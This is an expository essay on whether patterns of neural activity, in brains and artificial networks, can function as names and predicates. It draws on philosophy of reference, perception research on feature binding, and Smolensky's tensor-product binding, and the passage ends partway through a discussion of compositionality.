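# Whether Patterns of Neural Activity Can Work as Names and Predicates, and What That Means for Reading Artificial Networks

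## What names and predicates do, and how activity carries information

In a simple sentence such as "Kyoto is crowded", a name picks out a thing and a predicate describes it. Some philosophers think that the activity of a nervous system divides in the same way, and in the last few years researchers have found patterns inside artificial neural networks that can be described the same way. Someone with an itch on the foot can tell it from a tickle, and can tell that it is on the foot and not on the elbow. So something in the nervous system must differ between itches and tickles, and something must differ between foot and elbow. The first difference seems to play the role of the predicate in "my foot itches", and the second the role of "my foot". Austen Clark, a philosopher of mind, argued in 2000 that this comparison is more than a figure of speech.

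The comparison between neural activity and language is doubtful because words come from a stock of separate, repeatable symbols, while the activation patterns of a nervous system vary continuously. An activation pattern consists of the activity levels of many neurons at one moment, which can be written as a list of numbers (a vector). Whether such patterns can work as names or predicates depends on what names and predicates do, and on how activity can carry information at all.

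### Singular terms and general terms

Names belong to a wider family of expressions that philosophers call singular terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), a singular term refers to one particular object or individual, if it refers to anything. A proper name like "Kyoto" keeps the same referent across speakers and occasions, while a demonstrative like "that" can change its referent with each use and often needs a pointing finger or a glance to make it clear. Variables are also singular terms. Shapiro and Kouri Kissel, in *Classical First-Order Logic*, compare them to the pronoun in "When a dog is angry, it growls". Here "it" doesn't refer to a particular dog, but indicates that whichever dog is angry is also the one that growls.

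General terms, or predicates, describe things. "Crowded" is true of Kyoto, Cairo and some buses, and it can recur in any number of sentences about different things. Logicians write a capital letter for the predicate and a small one for the name, so "Fa" means that a is F. A predicate with two places, such as "is a parent of", takes two names, and their order matters, since "Pab" means that a is a parent of b and "Pba" means that b is a parent of a.

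Singular terms differ from general terms in the role they play, not in how many things they apply to. "Even prime" is true of exactly one number but is still a general term, because its role is to describe. "Santa Claus" is a name even though it refers to no one. The comparison with neurons is possible because things other than words might also fill these roles.

A name can also refer to someone whom the speaker can barely describe. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that a name refers through a description that the speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke objected that many people know only that Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet they are still asking about him when they ask "Who is Feynman?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a rival account to Kripke, Keith Donnellan and Peter Geach. On this account, the name refers to Feynman because a chain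 of earlier uses leads back to when someone gave him the name. If this account is even roughly right, a pattern that works as a name need not resemble or describe what it names.

### Misreference and misattribution

Picking something out and describing it can go wrong separately. Suppose a waiter tells a colleague "Table four wants the bill" when it was table five that asked. The waiter has the right request but the wrong table, which is misreference. If table four had instead asked for the menu, the waiter would have the right table but the wrong request, which is misattribution. The false sentence is the same in both cases, but the errors arise differently, and correcting them means replacing different halves of the sentence. A neural pattern can therefore suffer both kinds of error only if it has something like two halves, so that one could change while the other stayed the same.

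Whether an error is of one kind or the other can also depend on a theory of what fixes reference. In a case of David Kaplan's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker points over their shoulder at the place on the wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has always hung, and says that that is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Somebody has swapped the picture for one of Spiro Agnew, the American politician. Kaplan concluded in 1978 that the speaker had said something false about the picture of Agnew. Alex Radulescu holds that the speaker's intention fixes the reference, so "that" still refers to the picture of Carnap. Most philosophers who appeal to intentions have instead looked for limits on which intentions count. The same dispute arises for neurons and networks, which cannot point and may not have intentions.

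### Receptive fields, place codes and population codes

A pattern of activity carries information about something when the pattern varies with that thing, so that an observer could in principle infer one from the other. A neuron in the touch system, for example, has a receptive field, the patch of skin where contact changes its firing rate. Neurons with neighbouring receptive fields tend to lie near one another in the brain, and together they form a map of the body. The 2015 review *Biological and bionic hands* describes how Wilder Penfield found this map by stimulating the surface of the cortex in patients. As he moved the electrode away from the midline, the place where patients felt the sensation moved from the legs to the trunk, arm, hand and face.

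This is a place code, in which the set of active neurons, rather than how they fire, indicates where the contact is. Real touch neurons overlap too much for the simplest place code, in which each neuron would stand for its own patch of skin. The 2022 review *Somatotopic Mapping of the Fingers in the Somatosensory Cortex* found that neighbouring fingers share cortical territory even when experimenters stimulate only one of them, and that the sharing generally grows from the front of the touch cortex to the back, probably because receptive fields towards the back extend over several fingers. Location therefore depends on the distribution of activity over many neurons, which is called a population code.

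Take three neurons with receptive fields centred at 10, 20 and 30 cm along the arm. A touch makes them fire at 20, 80 and 40 spikes per second. To estimate where it landed, average the three centres and give each a weight equal to its neuron's firing rate:

(10 × 20 + 20 × 80 + 30 × 40) ÷ (20 + 80 + 40) = 3000 ÷ 140 ≈ 21.4 cm

No single neuron represents 21.4 cm. The middle one fires at 80, but it might also fire at 80 for a harder touch a little further away. Doubling all three rates, as a firmer press might, still gives 21.4 cm. Moving the touch slightly, so that the rates become 15, 75 and 50, gives 22.5 cm, with the same three neurons active and each rate changed by ten spikes or fewer. Neighbouring places have overlapping codes, which change gradually from one place to the next. Nothing in the brain has to do the division, as long as whatever lies downstream, such as the machinery that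 aims a scratching hand, responds differently to the different distributions.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *An Adaptation-Induced Repulsion Illusion in Tactile Spatial Perception*, give this weighted average as an example of how the brain might locate a touch, and use the idea to explain an illusion. They pressed two points, 30 mm apart, on one forearm of each of 20 people, who compared the gap with various gaps on the other arm. At first, a gap of about 29 mm on the other arm felt equal. The experimenters then vibrated the skin midway between the two points, which dulled it and raised the smallest force people could reliably detect there from 0.07 to 0.47 grams. Afterward, a gap of nearly 33 mm felt equal, as if the two points had moved apart, away from the dulled skin.

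If vibration near 10 cm cuts the first neuron's rate from 20 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the average for the same touch moves from 21.4 to 22.8 cm. The person would correctly feel a touch, but in the wrong place, which makes this a good candidate for misreference in a sensory system. It isn't proven, because Li and colleagues measured the felt distance between two points, not the felt position of each, and did not record from any neurons. Their explanation also assumes that the brain interprets the firing rates as usual, without correcting for the dulling.

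Itchiness is harder to trace in neural activity than its location. The 2025 paper *Similarities and differences in the response and molecular characteristics* reviews two conflicting results. Removing one class of sensory neurons reduced itching behaviour specifically, suggesting that those neurons were dedicated to itch. But a later experiment stimulated neurons of the same class in two different ways, and one produced itch while the other produced pain. *Pruriception and neuronal coding in nociceptor subtypes in human and nonhuman primates* (2021) reports that nobody had identified fibres dedicated to itch in monkeys or humans, since the fibres that respond to itch-inducing substances also respond to painful stimuli. It discusses a proposal that a few active fibres among many silent ones signal itch, while many active fibres in the same patch signal pain. If so, the same fibres help to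 carry both what the sensation is and where it is. The "itch" and "foot" parts of the pattern would then be two aspects of one population's activity and could not be physically separated.

### What later sections need from artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the result, usually after another simple operation. Training sets the weights. Most current language models are transformers, which work on a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary or, in a vision transformer, a patch of an image. The network turns each token into an activation vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and a stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. A language model then uses the last vector to score every token that might come next.

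Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. At each position, the network computes three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, which in most language models are that position and the earlier ones. Each comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The network turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the values. This average is the same kind of sum as the one that located the touch on the arm. Given the text "Ana has the cup and Ben has the key. Ben has the", attention can bring information about Ben's object to the final position, provided that something in the vectors marks the object as his.

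A direction in the space of activations is a fixed pattern of proportions among the units. In a toy network with two units, suppose the activation vector is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation's strength along that direction is the dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. When the strength along a direction rises and falls with a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French, researchers call that direction a feature direction for the property.

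One of the two main ways researchers find out what a pattern does is to train a probe, a small model that reads a property off a network's activations, and test it on new examples. Neuroscientists do the same with brain scans. In *Dynamic spatial coding in parietal cortex mediates tactile-motor transformation* (2023), a classifier used activity in several brain regions to predict which of a person's feet had been touched. It was right 53.8 to 55.0 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. That is a weak signal, though the range is typical for the method. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the rest of the system uses it.

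An intervention tests whether a network uses the information an activation carries. The researcher changes the activation while the network is running and observes the effect on the output. For example, adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the vector (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the strength from 2.6 to 4.6. If the direction matters for French, the network should now behave more as it does with French text. Another common method copies an activation from one run into another. Penfield's electrode was an intervention on a brain, and *Engineering Artificial Somatosensation Through Cortical Stimulation in Humans* (2018) reports a recent version. Current through some pairs of electrodes produced a feeling in a single finger, while other pairs produced a feeling across several neighbouring fingers. Four of the patients felt something vague over the whole hand. A weakness of interventions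 is that they can push a system into a state it would never reach by itself. In an artificial network, though, the researcher can set every number exactly and repeat the run as often as they like.

### The missing alphabet

A combinatorial alphabet is a finite set of distinct, recognisable symbols that can be combined by rule into longer expressions. Logic makes the idea exact. Shapiro and Kouri Kissel define a formal language as a collection of strings on a fixed alphabet, and show that each formula can be built in only one way. They note that a logician wants endlessly many names (a, a1, b23, d22), which would make the alphabet infinite if each name were a single character. A finite alphabet is enough if d22 counts as three characters, a letter and two numerals.

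Activation patterns lack the clear identity, separation and order of written symbols, which seems to count against calling them names or predicates. It is easy to tell when somebody has used the word "Kyoto" twice, but much harder to tell when a brain has produced the same pattern twice, if no two patterns match exactly and between any two there is a third. Combining patterns is a worse problem. The letters "a" and "b" both remain readable when written side by side. But if two touches land on the arm at once, at 10 and 30 cm, and the three neurons fire at 60, 20 and 60, the weighted average is 20 cm, where nobody touched. Li and colleagues avoid this in their own model, which has six neurons and two well-separated touches, by taking one average for each of the two humps of activity. But something must first divide the pattern into humps, whereas letters on a page are already separated by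 gaps. An activation pattern also has no word order, so it needs some other way to distinguish Pab from Pba.

A signal that varies continuously can still carry discrete symbols. In handwriting, an "a" can shade by degrees into an "o", but readers assign each mark to one of 26 letters and ignore the remaining variation, which is why a text can survive a thousand copyings. The weighted average has no such sorting step, so 21.4 cm and 22.5 cm remain two different places. This suits touch, because skin is continuous and rounding every touch to the nearest of 26 spots would make the code worse.

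Language models combine both arrangements. Their input and output are strings of tokens, which form a true alphabet, while every layer in between works on vectors that can vary by degrees. A model that answers correctly about Ben's key has kept Ana and Ben distinct across all those layers using only activation patterns.

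## Feature-placing language and the many-properties problem, 1940 to 1992

To use the name "Ana" properly, a speaker must be able to tell Ana from Ben and recognise her later. A nervous system that registers an itch on the foot may be unable to tell individuals apart or recognise them later. Several twentieth-century philosophers described simpler ways of speaking, in which speakers report what is present and where without mentioning any individual.

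In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940), Bertrand Russell suggested that "this is red" means "redness is here". On this view, "red" is a name, and the sentence has no real subject and predicate. A tomato would then be a bundle of qualities, such as redness and roundness, that exist together in one place. In lectures of 1918, he had held nearly the opposite view, that the only true names were words like "this", which stood for a patch of colour in the speaker's own experience. In both versions, "red" recurs wherever something is red, while what the other word refers to changes from patch to patch.

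### Strawson's language without things

Peter Strawson worked out a small language of this kind in a 1954 paper and in books from 1959 and 1974. It has words like "this", "here" and "now", the present tense of "to be", and feature terms such as "snow", "water" and "gold". Its sentences include "There is water here", "This is coal" and "Now it is raining". Strawson called them feature-placing sentences because we use them to say that a feature is present at a place. As Xiaoqiang Han explains, the feature is typically "a general kind of stuff" rather than a particular thing or a property of one.

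The language has no count nouns, such as "cat" or "apple". To use "cat", a speaker must know where one cat ends and the next begins, and what would make the cat on the wall the same one as this morning. A speaker can use "snow" without knowing anything like this. The language also lacks plurals, tenses other than the present, numbers, "not", "and", and any way to say that one thing is identical to another. Its speakers could report snow here and snow there, but not that there were two patches, or that one of them was left over from yesterday. Strawson thought such sentences supply the materials for talk about things, since a speaker of a richer language can count two patches where a speaker of this one places snow twice.

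Many reports of sensation fit this form without any strain: "It's cold here", "It smells musty there", and even "It hurts".

In work published in 1963, Wilfrid Sellars examined the view of Thomas Aquinas's followers that sensing, like thinking, is about something, and listed the words that a "vocabulary of sense" would contain. It would have predicates for the qualities that belong to each sense, such as "white" for sight, but no abstract nouns like "triangularity" and no words about words, like "signifies". Sellars left open whether it had "and", "or" and "not". Aquinas's followers held that the senses can express "this white thing" but cannot make the judgement "this thing is white". But "this white thing" contains the word "this", which refers to something, and Sellars's list has only predicates.

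### Jackson's objection to sensing in adverbs

Someone who hallucinates a red square seems to be aware of something red, though nothing red is there. Some philosophers, including Russell in 1918, concluded that the person is aware of a private mental object. Adherents of the adverbial theory of perception wanted to avoid such objects. They said that having a limp means walking in a certain way, not owning a thing called a limp, and that experiencing red similarly means sensing in a certain way, "redly".

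Frank Jackson objected in 1977 that this theory can't handle experiences with several properties, an objection now called the many-properties problem. Crane and Grzankowski (2022), in *The significance of the many property problem*, present it as a dilemma. An experience of a red square and a green circle differs from an experience of a red circle and a green square, but the theory describes the person as sensing redly, squarely, greenly and circularly in both cases. Adding "to-the-left-ly" and "to-the-right-ly" lengthens the list without showing which properties go together.

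Adverbialists could instead treat "red-square-ly" as a single word, which does separate the two cases. But then they cannot explain why anyone who senses red-square-ly must also sense redly, because "red" is no more a meaningful part of that word than "cat" is of "cattle". They would also need 1,000 fused adverbs to cover every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, instead of 30 separate ones.

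Michael Tye, who later gave up the adverbial theory, tried in 1989 to repair it with variables. He proposed that there are regions x and y such that a perceiver, Otto, senses redly and squarely at x and greenly and circularly at y. Austen Clark tested this proposal on a simpler pair of experiences, in which Otto either sees a red square or sees something red and, separately, something square. The analysis can distinguish the two only if it states whether x and y are the same region.

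Suppose that "x = y" describes the world and not what Otto senses. At dusk, a person looking through a window may see the square outline of a building outside and a red reflection in the glass, at different depths. With enough mirrors, an experimenter could probably make the red and the square come from the same place while still appearing to be in two. The regions would then be identical, but Otto would not see a red square. Conversely, at a quick glance, people sometimes seem to see a red square when the red and the square were in different places.

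If Otto instead senses that x is the same as y, we get the right answer in both cases, but he is now sensing a fact about two regions, which is no longer a way of sensing. Tye's own solution was an operator that combines "red" and "square" into "red-with-square". Clark complained that this requires a new predicate for every combination of features, but that complaint seems weak, since a rule can build such predicates from a small stock, as grammar builds sentences. A better objection is that "with" now means that the red and the square belong to the same thing, which reintroduces the shared subject.

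D'Ambrosio's *The many-property problem is your problem, too* argues that several widely accepted theories of perception also face this problem, and offers a solution that adverbialists can adopt, in which the meaning of a complex adverb does depend on its parts. Crane and Grzankowski think that all the leading theories take certain facts about experience for granted, and that Jackson's problem is therefore not by itself a good reason to reject adverbialism. Brains and networks face the problem under any theory, because a system that can tell the two scenes apart must have some way of grouping their features.

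### Why another quality cannot do the work of a subject

Clark later stated the difficulty in a form that shows exactly what is missing. Imagine choosing between two colour schemes for a room, matte red beside glossy green or glossy red beside matte green. Suppose that one part of the visual brain registers textures and another registers colours. From their reports, someone might argue:

Something is matte.
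Something is red.
Therefore, something is both matte and red.

The argument is invalid, since the second colour scheme makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Naming the matte thing a and the red thing b shows how to mend it:

a is matte.
b is red.
a = b.
Therefore, something is both matte and red.

The identity can be partial. If the matte area and the red area overlap, the place where they overlap is both matte and red. But without at least partial identity, the conclusion doesn't follow.

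It is tempting to avoid the identity by treating location as one more quality. Call the quality of being on the left "hither" and the quality of being on the right "thither". The two schemes then become:

matte and red and hither and green and glossy and thither
glossy and red and hither and matte and green and thither

These are the same six items in a different order, and order makes no difference to a list joined by "and". Adding brackets, as in "(matte and red and hither)", makes no difference either, just as it makes none in 2 + (3 + 4). Brackets would help only if they meant "these belong to one thing", which the list was supposed to express without them. A list of qualities also can't represent two identical red spots, because "red and red" means the same as "red".

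In 1992 W. V. Quine used a pebble to draw the same contrast. A white pebble and a blue flower nearby are enough to make "there's a pebble, and there's blue" true. "There's a blue pebble" requires more, because the blue and the pebble must coincide or largely overlap. Quine wrote, "Conjunction is too loose." The tighter construction is joint predication, in which two predicates apply to a single subject.

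By one test, "here" is the subject and "red" the predicate, even though Russell had proposed calling "red" the name. Rudolf Carnap pointed out in 1928 that, in a single experience, two places can have the same colour, but one place cannot have two colours. Strawson generalised the point in 1974. Predicates come in families whose members exclude one another, so a patch that is red all over can't also be green all over. Subjects don't exclude one another in this way, since one patch's being red never prevents another from being red.

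The derivation shows that the texture and the colour need a common subject, but not that the subject must be a place. "Item 1 is matte" and "item 1 is red" would work equally well if something in the system kept track of the items. A system might also do without separate premises by having a detector for every combination of properties, or by combining vectors, as researchers proposed from 1986 onwards. We cannot determine by logic which of these methods people use.

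### Searching for a green T

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people join features by location. In their theory, the visual system registers colours and shapes separately, each across the whole scene at once. Attention then moves from one location to the next, joining the features at each. If so, finding a colour should take about as long among many items as among few, but finding a combination of features should take longer with every item added.

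They tested this on six people, who looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed a key to show whether a target was present. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts. In the other it was any blue letter or any S. When the target was present, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search for a green T, but only 3.1 to the search for a blue letter or an S. At those rates, going from 1 letter to 30 adds about 830 milliseconds in the first condition and 90 in the second. When the green T was absent, each extra letter added 67.1 milliseconds, roughly twice as much as when it was present. That fits with people stopping their search when they find the target, on average about halfway through the letters.

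When the card held a single letter, people responded to a green T (422 milliseconds) as fast as to an S (426) or a blue letter (446). The green T became hard to find only when the card also held letters whose features could be confused with its own, as in Jackson's argument. Two participants continued for 1,664 trials and still searched in the same way, so they don't seem to have developed a detector for green Ts. Pashler (1987) disputed one part of the account, that people search letter by letter. His experiments suggested that they move between fairly large clumps of items and search each clump all at once.

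Search times alone don't show that place joins the features. Treisman and Gelade tested this more directly by briefly showing people 12 letters and asking which of two targets was among them and where it was. In some displays, the target was a combination of features, a pink X or a blue O among pink Os and blue Xs. In others, it was either orange or an H, a feature no other letter had. When people put the target far from its true position, they identified combinations correctly 50 per cent of the time in one experiment and 45 per cent in another, where guessing would give 50. They identified single features correctly 68 and 75 per cent of the time. Both kinds of display lasted equally long in the second experiment, so the difference was not due to longer viewing.

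People therefore had to know roughly where a pink X was to know that it was present, as one would expect if the place is the common subject of "pink" and "X". The result for single features is harder to reconcile with a model of sensing based on Strawson's feature-placing language. If people can register orange without any idea of where it is, the senses can sometimes supply a predicate whose only subject is "somewhere in the display".

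### When features join wrongly

If attention joins features, overloading it should produce wrong combinations. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested this in five experiments, reported in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. To occupy participants' attention, they asked them to report two digits at the sides of a display before reporting on the items in between.

Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one of these experiments. Three coloured letters appeared between the digits, and people had to say whether they included, for example, a red N. Some displays without a red N held a green N, a red X and a blue S, so people could attach the X's red to the N. Others held a green N, a brown X and a blue S, with no red at all. People wrongly reported a red N on 35 per cent of the first kind and 22 per cent of the second. When a red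 N was present, they reported it 68 per cent of the time. The 22 per cent is a rough measure of guessing and misjudged colours. The obvious explanation for the other 13 percentage points is that people saw red correctly but attached it to the N.

Such an error can look like misattribution, because the N is picked out and then given the wrong colour, but the evidence suggests misreference, in which a correct description ends up with the wrong subject. A system that merely misjudged the N's colour should be no more likely to choose red when something else in the display is red, yet these errors were more common in that case. The list of features did not change, so this is also the error one would expect from a brain that registers features separately and has to join them afterwards.

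People rarely notice such mistakes in daily life. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) summarises Treisman and Schmidt's explanation. Knowing that grass is green and the sky is blue keeps many features matched to the right objects. When features could easily be swapped, as with the colours of cars, nothing alerts people to the error unless they look again, and once they attend to the car they see it correctly.

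The evidence that these errors occur is stronger than the evidence that attention plays a role in them. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the busy-attention and free-attention conditions in the 1982 experiments also differed in display duration, uncertainty about position, and how soon people had to report. When Navon and Ehrlich removed those differences, people combined features wrongly more often than they misperceived them, whether or not their attention was busy.

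The role of place has better support. The review *A world unglued* discusses patients with simultanagnosia, who have great difficulty seeing more than one object at a time. One patient, RM, was very poor at reporting where items were on a screen and often joined features wrongly. He did badly, for instance, when he had to read a coloured word and ignore a white one. The theory predicts that these two problems occur together, though a single patient can't show that the first caused the second.

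It's less clear that features start out with no location at all. Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, asked people to look for a plus sign among horizontal and vertical lines and then count the items. If two lines fuse into an illusory plus, five items should become four. But people who reported an illusory plus did not count fewer items. They were also less confident about it than about a real plus, whereas Treisman wrote in 1986 that some participants were so convinced by their illusions that they demanded to see the display again. Hann concluded that Treisman's theory could not explain the results, and considered that the brain might keep two records of each feature, one with its location and one without.

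Prinzmetal's own experiments suggest that grouping matters as well as distance. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in two rows of circles, shown for about 80 milliseconds. On the key trials there was no plus, but one circle contained a vertical bar and another a horizontal one. The bars kept the same positions while the arrangement of the circles changed, so that the bars fell either in the same row or in different rows. People wrongly reported a plus on 22 per cent of trials when the bars shared a row and 15 per cent when they didn't. With two vertical or two horizontal bars, which could not form a plus, the rates were 7 and 5 per cent. If only the bars' locations had mattered, sharing a row should have made no difference. People seem to have joined the bars partly because they belonged to the same group of shapes, so the common subject may be more like an object than a bare place.

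## Combining patterns without stringing words together, 1986 to 2000

A nervous system has to use levels of activity to represent that a colour and a shape belong together, whether a place or an object joins them. From the mid-1980s, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether activation patterns could do this without in effect becoming a written language.

### Concepts as positions

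If a network has three units, their activity levels are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A network with 1,000 units has a 1,000-dimensional space. In work published from 1986 onwards, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in such a space, and that things with similar meanings lie close together. Philosophers call this view state-space semantics. The concept of red would be the region where a trained network's activity ends up when light arrives from tomatoes, fire engines and other red things. The view doesn't need a set of discrete symbols, since a point can move from red towards orange by any amount.

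Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list some evidence for this view. People largely agree about which things are similar, and they recognise a word faster just after a related one. They treat some members of a category as more typical than others, as one would expect if robins lie nearer the middle of the bird region than penguins do.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the view can't explain how two people could share a concept. No two brains have the same number of neurons or the same connections, so a position in one brain's space means nothing in another's unless the dimensions match. Two dimensions match if they stand for the same property. But the theory was supposed to explain when two things stand for the same property, so the explanation is circular. If a point instead gets its meaning from its relations to all the other points, then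 what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb", and it seems that no two people ever mean the same thing.

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that meaning depends on relations between points, but argued that comparison is still possible. In the 1998 paper and a longer article in 2000, they proposed measuring the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of inputs within each network, then correlating the two sets of distances. Suppose three colour samples lie 3, 4 and 5 apart in one network and 6, 8 and 10 apart in another. The correlation is 1, the maximum, even if one network has two units and the other has seven.

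They tried this on networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they supplied the same light readings as decimals, as binary digits, or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The 1998 paper reports correlations above 0.87 between networks with the same input format but different random starting weights, and above 0.8 between networks with different formats. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 units in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.934 with others of the same format.

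The decimals, bumps and binary digits were less different than they sound. Before any training, the decimals and bumps were almost perfectly correlated, and the binary digits correlated with both at about 0.6. Serial numbers, which gave each sample's place in a list sorted by colour, were a harder test because they were nearly unrelated to the other formats. In the second experiment, networks trained on serial numbers correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on light readings. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training had probably lowered the figure, but the result suggests that networks can learn the same five labels while arranging the colours quite differently.

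Their measure also depends on knowing which point in one network corresponds to which in the other, and they matched points by the colour sample that produced them. Someone who thinks causes fix reference, as Kripke did for names, could say that the sample gives the two points a common meaning and that their arrangement adds little. A similar method, Representational Similarity Analysis, has since become popular in neuroscience and AI. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers using it have reached contradictory findings because they draw mistaken conclusions from it about how the systems work.

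Even if Laakso and Cottrell are right, a position in activation space is at best a predicate. It can represent red, but not that red is on the left and green is on the right. Averaging the points for red and green gives a point between them, which may represent a third colour.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. They argued that such networks could not be a theory of thinking because their patterns of activity lack parts. They defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, which combine into larger symbols as words combine into sentences.

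They compared two simple machines that infer A from "A & B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever any expression of the form "P & Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The "A" is physically part of "A & B". The connectionist machine has a unit labelled "A & B", which excites another unit labelled "A". The first unit has no parts corresponding to the "A" and "B" in its label, and changing the labels wouldn't affect what the machine does.

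A connectionist might try to represent "John loves Mary" with three active units, labelled John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. Adding "Bill hates Sally" would also activate Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The same six units would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. This is the many-properties problem again, with people and verbs in place of colours and shapes. A unit for "John as the one who loves Mary" would separate the two cases, but the network would need roughly as many units as there are sentences. George Miller estimated that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

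Their main argument concerns what they called systematicity. A native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone using a phrase book could learn one sentence without understanding the other. Likewise, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. If the thoughts had no parts, there would be no reason why someone who could think one should be able to think the other.

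Fodor and Pylyshyn extended this to animals without language. If an animal could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never the picture where the triangle is larger, they would call it "aRb sighted but bRa blind". They cited no experiments, but were "prepared to bet" that such animals are unusual. Sensation gives a more persuasive example. If someone could feel an itch on the foot and a tickle on the elbow, but not a tickle on the foot, we would look for a special explanation.

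One could build only networks that have a unit for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this restates the fact that needs explaining, since nothing about networks favours building them that way.

Connectionists therefore faced a dilemma. If their patterns have no parts, their networks can only associate one pattern with another, and systematicity remains unexplained. If the patterns do have parts, and the network's operations depend on them, then the network just implements a symbol system in neurons, as a laptop implements one in transistors. That would be worth knowing, but it would leave the classical theory of thinking unchanged.

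### Multiplying a colour by a place

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Paul Smolensky tried to avoid the dilemma by combining patterns without placing them side by side. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", the roles are first, second and third position, and the fillers are letters. In a scene, the roles could be places and the fillers colours.

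Let red = (1, 0), green = (0, 1), here = (1, 0) and there = (0, 1). Adding up the vectors for "red here, green there" gives

red + here + green + there = (2, 2)

and "green here, red there" gives (2, 2) as well, because the order of addition makes no difference. (Addition fails only when everything goes into one vector. Language models keep a separate vector for each token, and some bind two tokens by adding matching markers to them.)

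Smolensky multiplied before adding. The outer product, or tensor product, of two vectors contains every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. With two colour units and two place units, that makes four products, which fit in a grid with a row for each colour unit and a column for each place unit. Red times here has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and green times there has a 1 in the bottom right. Adding the two grids gives the first of these scenes:

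red here, green there: top row (1, 0), bottom row (0, 1)

green here, red there: top row (0, 1), bottom row (1, 0)

The sums now differ. Taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0) shows what is here. In the first scene, the top row gives 1 and the bottom row gives 0, so the answer is (1, 0), which is red. In the second scene, the answer is (0, 1), which is green.

This is joint predication. Smolensky explains in a footnote that, in the simplest case, an active unit in the grid means that one thing has both properties. The grid can also represent two red spots, which the list of qualities could not, because "red here, red there" has a top row of (1, 1). Because the same multiplication binds any colour to any place, a network that can represent "red here, green there" can also represent the reverse. The same is true of Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, with John and the girl as fillers and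 lover and loved as roles.

Multiplication treats colours and places alike, so nothing in a single product makes "here" the name and "red" the predicate. We could equally multiply by "red" to find out where the red is. Smolensky noticed that the two differ once several products are added. A role, such as a place, usually has one filler, such as a colour, which can also fill other roles. If both places are red, multiplying by "here" still gives red, but multiplying by "red" gives (1, 1), the sum of the patterns for the two places. Carnap and Strawson had found the same difference between subjects and predicates.

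### When places overlap

The vectors for here and there have so far been as distinct as two letters, but the place codes of real neurons overlap. Suppose that there = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length as before but now points partly in the same direction as here. The grid for "red here, green there" becomes

top row (1, 0), bottom row (0.6, 0.8)

and asking what is here gives (1, 0.6), which is red contaminated with green. Smolensky calls this intrusion. When the place vectors have equal lengths, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. Had "there" been (0.28, 0.96), further from "here", the answer would have been (1, 0.28). At (0.96, 0.28) it would have been (1, 0.96), with red and green almost equally strong. The binding error therefore grows gradually as the places become more alike.

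People seem to make the same kind of error, misreference, when they see a green N and a red X but report a red N. If the brain bound features in this way, and a later stage selected the strongest colour with some random noise, people would make these errors more often between neighbouring places than between distant ones.

The exact colour can still be recovered despite the overlap. Multiplying the rows by (1, −0.75) instead of by "here" gives 1 for the top row and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the bottom, which is pure red. Smolensky proved that an exact key always exists if the vectors for the occupied places are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. But the right key for "here" depends on which other places are in use, so something has to calculate or learn it. With two place units, at most two place vectors can be independent, so a third colour in the scene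 would make some error unavoidable.

Roles intrude on each other less in larger networks. If the role vectors point in random directions, the expected intrusion of one role into another is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of role units. Smolensky's formula gives about 0.08 for 100 units and 0.008 for 10,000. At those sizes, the network can hold about 13 and 126 bindings before the expected intrusions add up to as much as the correct answer. He considered this estimate very conservative, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The memory gets gradually less accurate as bindings are added, rather than filling up as it would with 13 separate slots. However, it needs many units, since 100 colour units and 100 place units need 10,000 products.

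### Parts that leave no trace on the page

A grid with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) doesn't contain green the way the word "evergreen" does, and van Gelder (1989) argued in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* that it doesn't have to. He distinguished two ways a whole can have parts. In a concatenative scheme, such as English or logic, every expression physically contains its parts, so there is a "P" in "P & Q". A functional scheme needs only general, reliable procedures for making the whole out of the parts and for getting them back.

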